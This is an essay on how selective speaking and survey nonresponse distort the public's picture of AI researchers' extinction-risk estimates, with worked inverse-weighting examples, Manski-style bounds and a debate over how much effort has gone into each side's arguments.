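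That is too few people for a reliable average. Most of the staff who spoke said they were afraid but didn't say how likely they thought disaster was, so their statements give much more evidence about their mood than about their risk estimates. If employers had been hiding a large, relaxed majority, those people did not come forward when their colleagues began to speak, though they also had the least reason to.

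The same figures could reassure or frighten the public. Someone who had followed the subject through interviews with Yudkowsky would have learned that a leading safety researcher at Anthropic might put the risk much lower. But millions of people were hearing for the first time that AI researchers discuss such odds, and they compared 10% with the risk they would accept from an aeroplane or a medicine, not with 95%. The average estimate among visible speakers can therefore fall while the public becomes more afraid.

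An anonymous poll of every researcher at a lab would show whether people like Hubinger or people like Hadfield are more common there. No frontier lab appears to have published one.

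## Correcting the public picture

Without such a poll, the public mostly has to judge researchers by the ones it hears from. Statisticians often correct a lopsided sample by inverse weighting, where each observed person counts as one divided by their chance of being observed. The method works perfectly on the invented field of 1,000 researchers because we know everyone's chances, but it works much less well on real people.

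### Running the example backwards

The public hears 45 of the 1,000 researchers. Four of those 45 put the risk at 2%, and each had a 1% chance of being heard, so each counts as 100 researchers. The 25 who put it at 70% each had a 25% chance, so each counts as only four researchers.

| Risk estimate | People heard | Chance of being heard | Each counts as | Researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
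| 2% | 4 | 1% | 100 | 400 |
| 10% | 6 | 2% | 50 | 300 |
| 25% | 10 | 5% | 20 | 200 |
| 70% | 25 | 25% | 4 | 100 |

The weighted mean is 15.8%, the true figure, instead of the 46% that the public heard.

The recovered mean depends only on the ratios between the chances of being heard. Halving all four chances doubles the recovered number of researchers from 1,000 to 2,000 but leaves the mean at 15.8%. A mistake about one group's chance does change the mean. If someone thinks the researchers at 70% had a 12.5% chance of being heard, each of the 25 who were heard counts as eight people, and the mean rises to 20.7%. If they think the chance was 50%, the mean falls to 12.9%.

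Nobody knows these chances for real researchers. To find the chance for people at 70%, we would divide the number we hear from by the number who exist, and the number who exist is what we are trying to find out.

Survey organisers avoid this circularity by weighting on traits they know for everyone, such as age or employer. That works only if the people who answer hold the same views as people in the same category who don't. This is a poor assumption for public speakers, because a junior academic who gives interviews about extinction probably doesn't have the same risk estimate as one who never mentions it.

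Weighting can fail badly even with excellent data. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a Covid-19 vaccine. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week and weighted them by traits such as age and gender. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. The Census Bureau's survey also weighted by education and race, but its estimate was still 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited much more carefully, was off by about four points.

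Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. They could measure the error because the government had counted the vaccinations. Nobody keeps an official count of what researchers believe about AI, so a correction to the public picture could be just as inaccurate without anyone noticing.

### Luck and people who never speak

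Even with the right chances, the recovered mean depends heavily on a few quiet people. On average the public hears four of the 400 researchers at 2%, but two more or two fewer is normal. If the public hears two, the recovered mean rises to about 19%, and if it hears six, the mean falls to 13.5%. About one time in 50 the public hears none of them, and the mean is 25%. Hearing one more researcher at 70% changes the mean by only about 0.2 points.

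Because the weights are so unequal, the 45 speakers provide only about as much information as 17 equally weighted speakers would. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they compare patients who had very different chances of getting a treatment. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) warns that chances close to zero or one give some patients extreme weights and make the results unstable.

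People with no chance of being heard are a worse problem. If the researchers at 2% never spoke, a reconstruction from the other 41 speakers would show a field of 600 people with a mean of 25%, and the data would not show that 400 were missing. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) notes that most surveys include a small fraction of "hardcore nonrespondents", who have effectively no chance of answering. The fraction may not be small among AI researchers, since some work under strict media rules and others ignore every request from a stranger.

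The only remedy is to guess the missing views from the views of similar people. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) makes the same point about patients who could never have joined a medical trial, for whom weighting fails and any estimate depends heavily on the model used to fill in the missing data.

Assuming that lab staff under a ban think like researchers elsewhere can distort the estimate for the whole field, even if every outsider answers honestly. In the invented field, the assumption gives the correct mean of 15.8% if the labs employ half of each group. But if they employ 300 of the people at 2%, 200 of those at 10% and nobody more worried, the researchers outside the labs have a mean of 26.4%, so the estimate for the field is more than ten points too high.

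### What a survey shows without assumptions

A more cautious approach is to ask how wrong a result could possibly be. Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed that when people don't answer a survey, the data can still set limits on the true figure, even if nobody is willing to assume anything about the missing answers. To find the limits, suppose that all the silent people would have given the lowest possible answer, and then that all of them would have given the highest:

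lowest possible share = share among those who answered × response rate

highest possible share = lowest possible share + share of people who did not answer

O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers to take a survey. Of the 3,718 who named their greatest worry, about 126 (3.4%) named existential risk. From the survey alone, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 0.1%, if none of the 95,798 who did not answer would have named it, to 96%, if all of them would have.

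The same calculation gives rough limits for two other surveys.

| Result | Share of invited people who answered | Published figure | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues: share most worried about existential risk | 4% | 3.4% | 0.1–96% |
| Grace and colleagues: mean risk estimate | 14% | 16% | 2–88% |
| Bensinger: mean on the wrong-goals question | 38% | 40% | 15–77% |

Bensinger's survey was by far the smallest but has the narrowest range, because the range depends on the share of invited people who answer, not on their number. Medians are even less certain. If fewer than half of the people invited to a survey answer, the missing answers could put the median anywhere, so the AI researchers' median of 5% has no such limits.

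Few people would believe either end of these ranges. The statistician William Cochran considered similar limits in the 1950s and abandoned them because they were often too wide to be useful. But the ranges still show how much of a published result comes from assumptions. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, argues that "data alone do not suffice" and that every such inference needs assumptions about the people studied and how they came to be in the sample.

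A useful compromise is to state an assumption openly and see how far it narrows the range. Dominitz and Manski (2024) did this in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* for a summer 2024 *New York Times*/Siena College poll. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and got 1,532 responses. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points.

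| Assumption about the voters who did not respond | Support for Trump |
|---|---|
| They have the same preferences as those who did | 54.4% ± 2.5 |
| None | 50.1% ± 49.3 |
| Between 30% and 70% of them prefer Trump | 50.1% ± 19.7 |
| They prefer him less than respondents do, by at most 10 points | 49.5% ± 5.1 |

A small margin of error can therefore depend almost entirely on an assumption about people who never answered the phone. Dominitz and Manski add that weighting by race or age doesn't narrow the range by itself, because the pollster still knows nothing about the people in each category who didn't respond.

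Most of the AI researchers invited to take the survey didn't answer. If they would name existential risk between a third as often and three times as often as those who did, the share among everyone invited is between 1.2% and 10%. For that share to reach half, they would have to name it about 15 times as often. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative, but a difference that large seems very unlikely. Their conclusion that most researchers worry more about something else is therefore fairly safe, but the 3.4% figure is uncertain.

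### Estimating what silent people think

Selection models try to estimate how people who don't respond differ from those who do. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known one in the 1970s. *Sample selection models for discrete and other non-Gaussian response variables* (2016) describes his example of women's wages. Heckman wanted to know what determined them, but he could see wages only for women who had jobs. The others would probably have earned less, so leaving them out would distort the results. His method uses one equation for whether a person appears in the data and another for their wage or, in a survey about AI, their risk estimate. It then checks whether the unexplained parts of the two equations are correlated. If unusually eager respondents also give unusually high risk estimates, people who didn't respond probably have lower ones, and the model lowers the average.

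To do this reliably, the model needs a variable that affects whether people answer but not what they believe. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) notes that economists have struggled to find convincing examples. For instance, living near a television studio might get a researcher more interviews, but researchers in big media cities may also hold different views.

Survey organisers can learn about people who are reluctant to respond by randomly varying how much encouragement each person gets. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) used a survey sent to 131,672 American professors. The organisers randomly chose who would get reminders and who would get rewards, such as a chance to win a gift card. About 1.9% of professors who got neither completed the survey, compared with 4.5% of those who got the most of both. Comparing these groups' answers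 gives some idea of what more reluctant professors think.

Existing AI surveys are less suitable. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no rewards and planned the same two reminders for everyone. A future survey could randomly vary the rewards and reminders. To study public speakers, someone could collect anonymous risk estimates from a large group of researchers, offer media training and introductions to reporters to a randomly chosen half, and record who then appeared in the news. Nobody seems to have done this.

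An easier method is to compare people who answer the first email with those who answer only after a reminder. *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (2024) develops this method, which requires little more than a record of when each request went out and when each answer came back. The method assumes that the reminder changes who answers but not what they say.

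Some models work without a lottery or reminders and rely instead on assumptions about how people's answers are distributed. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) checked one of these models by adding information on how easily people could get online. The estimated link between answering and opinion barely changed when the model assumed that half of the people were missing, and changed slightly more, by up to 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, when it assumed that 80% were. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 96% are missing, so the result would depend even more on the model.

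Comparisons with official records suggest considerable caution about all these methods. For *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues ran a survey about work and compared its results with government data on the whole population, including nonparticipants. Several existing corrections gave either very wide ranges or answers far from the truth. Payments and reminder emails also changed the mix of participants in opposite directions. Someone who found that late respondents were calmer about AI might conclude that nonrespondents were calmer still, even though a payment would have brought in more worried people. Dutz and colleagues got closer to the truth with a model that allowed for two hidden reasons for not taking part.

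### A practical procedure

Most readers can't run an experiment, but they can still improve on the impression they get from the news:

1. Choose the group and the exact question.
2. Start from the best survey of that group, and decide how different the missing people could plausibly be.
3. Use public statements to learn researchers' reasons, not to count how many researchers share a view.
4. Adjust separately for shading.

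Among people who lead work on existential risk, estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 depend a lot on which group is asked. The lowest estimate among the 59 people at the 2026 summit was 5%. But one commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* cited a forecasting tournament whose participants included experts on the risks and people with excellent forecasting records. Leaving out the top and bottom 5%, their estimates of extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37%. The tournament's question was narrower than the summit's, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

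The summit survey, with its mean of 34%, is a reasonable starting point for estimating the views of leaders in the field. Suppose the invitees represented only 30% of the field, as one critic guessed, and the other 70% have a mean between 15% and 55%. The mean for the whole field would then be between 21% and 49%. Though wide, that range is enough to show that neither Yudkowsky's estimate nor LeCun's is typical.

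Public statements then help explain the numbers. David Clyde feared any path without a negotiated slowdown, while Jeremy Hadfield thought the pace was not yet dangerous. Their statements show that lab staff hold both positions, but not which is more common. They also suggest that a good survey should ask separately about the pace of development and the risk of extinction, since Hadfield commented only on the pace.

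Shading needs its own correction because it can hide the effect of selective speaking. In an earlier version of the invented example, speakers who believed 70% said 40% in public, and those who believed 25% said 15%, so the public heard an average of 27%. Inverse weighting alone would lower this to 10.8%, and correcting only for shading would raise it to 46%. Applying both corrections gives the true figure of 15.8%.

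In practice, selection effects are hard to distinguish from the effects of respondents knowing who is asking. A reader commenting on *Existential risk from AI survey results* thought that Bensinger's unusually high results might combine small effects of both, and of chance. Weighting the responses could not separate the first two.

### How corrections go wrong

A common mistake is to correct survey results for journalists' preferences, even though a survey doesn't depend on whom they choose to quote. If someone surveyed all 1,000 invented researchers and then applied the weights meant for public speakers, the mean would fall from the true 15.8% to 6%.

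People can also correct for selection effects twice without doing any arithmetic. In a 2023 online debate, a participant who put the risk at about 5% said they found the pessimists' arguments persuasive but had already lowered their estimate because of worries about selection and groupthink. If they lowered it again after reading a new article about selection effects, they would be counting the same worry twice. The participant also pointed out that such discounts give pessimists a reason to exaggerate.

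Another mistake is to correct only for pessimists. In the earlier example, the invented researchers at 2% and 70% were four times as likely to be heard as the rest, and the public average was almost exactly right. Adjusting for the overrepresentation of the pessimists but not the sceptics would lower that average to 8.3%, about half the true figure.

Surveys have selection effects too, because critics such as Thomas Dietterich refuse to take part, but people who distrust public voices may overlook this. Bradley and colleagues write that a survey shown to be biased on one question is not a representative sample for any other, though it might get some answers right by chance. For instance, if a survey greatly over-represented academics, readers would need further evidence before relying on its average risk estimate.

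### Whether selection shows who is right

Even a perfect correction would show only what researchers believe about how dangerous AI is. If their average estimate turned out to be 15% instead of 46%, they could still all be overestimating or underestimating the danger.

Selection weakens any argument that relies on how many people publicly express a view. If pessimists were 10% of the field but eight times as likely as their colleagues to be heard, they would make up about 47% of the researchers in the news. Someone who became worried because "all the experts" seemed worried should become less worried after learning about this selection.

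Someone who became worried because of a particular argument has no reason to change their mind when they learn about these selection effects. Evan Hubinger said publicly that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Whether that is true doesn't depend on why he posted it, how many colleagues agreed or how many journalists quoted him. The same goes for a sceptic's argument that current methods will never produce superintelligence.

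Most people lack the time or training to judge every argument themselves, so they have to rely partly on what experts think. An average of expert opinion that is corrected for selection effects matters a great deal to them. Even experts who judge the arguments directly can only judge those that somebody has made.

### Selection among arguments

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), Nuño Sempere thinks these selection effects are a serious problem, because far more work has gone into the case for danger than into the case against. Readers who compare the two will find the case for danger more polished, whether or not it is true.

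Sempere's colleagues in forecasting compared this with religious apologetics. Far more people work full time defending Christianity than refuting it, so even a fair-minded reader may find the believers have an answer to everything. Sempere said no conspiracy was needed to explain why the Middle Ages produced so many proofs of God's existence, and he did not accuse anyone of dishonesty.

A member of MIRI's staff answered him at length and thought the effect was real but minor, because people had by then been arguing about AI risk for decades. Even if ten times as much effort had gone into one side, the imbalance would matter much less in the search for a thousandth argument than for a tenth. Interested readers could look up the main points on both sides.

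More work on both sides could close most of the gap in known arguments, even if the ratio of effort stays the same. Suppose each side has 20 good arguments to find, and each year of work uncovers half of those still missing. After ten years of work on the case for danger and one on the case against, researchers would have found about 20 arguments for danger and 10 against. After 40 years on the first and four on the second, they would have found about 20 and 19.

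But the calculation assumes that both sides do the same kind of work. The MIRI employee thought critics might have put in more effort overall, but of a shallower kind, enough to win a casual argument or write a newspaper column. If some arguments take years to develop, critics could write any number of columns without discovering them.

He also thought selection in the wider world probably favoured the sceptics. Machine-learning researchers have social and financial reasons to argue that their field is safe, they greatly outnumber people who work on AI risk, and the public tends to defer to them. MIRI's incentives had not favoured pessimism either. The investor Peter Thiel, its first big donor, liked its early enthusiasm for technology and stopped giving money within a few years, after deciding it had become too gloomy.

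Sempere replied that MIRI employed people to communicate its views, but no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to argue the opposite. The employee pointed to his published list of reasons to worry less. Another participant objected that one list counted for little compared with everything MIRI had written about the danger.

The employee answered that critics could make it impossible for a pessimist to be believed. If a pessimist gives more arguments for danger than for safety, critics assume that something has been left out, and if the numbers are equal, they conclude that the pessimist can't really be so worried. He is right that a long list of arguments on one side is not evidence of bias, because an honest person who thinks the danger is great will also have more reasons to think so.

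Sempere said he could still learn from filtered evidence if it was strong. An experiment, a mathematical proof or a very compelling argument would change his mind, but a loose chain of reasoning about imprecise concepts would do so much less. This seems sensible, because anyone can repeat an experiment, whichever side paid for it, while a loose argument often depends on which objections somebody has thought to raise.

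Some arguments for danger may be missing too. A contributor to another discussion pointed out that the most convincing case for a high risk estimate might involve explaining how easily someone could build a dangerous AI. A responsible researcher who knew of such an argument would not publish it. Readers can't check how many such arguments exist, so this possibility is a poor reason to raise a risk estimate.

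The dispute also affects how to read the link that Field found between knowing little about AI safety and worrying little about it. Field calls this a gap in "safety literacy", but if Sempere is right, some of the least informed experts might, after studying the subject, develop better objections than any yet published. A trial could pay randomly chosen AI researchers to study the best arguments on both sides for a month, then compare their risk estimates with those of colleagues who had not. But the trial could test only existing arguments.

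Inverse weighting has the same limit, since it can make a quiet group count for more but cannot recover the views of a group that never speaks or arguments that nobody has worked out. One of Sempere's colleagues suspected that if sceptics had to explain their doubts straight away, people who worry about AI risk could answer most of them, but that the sceptics might do much better after years of work. Critics have made some progress on their arguments since Sempere wrote. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025, and O'Donovan and colleagues think most researchers' worries fit its outlook better than they fit talk of superintelligence.
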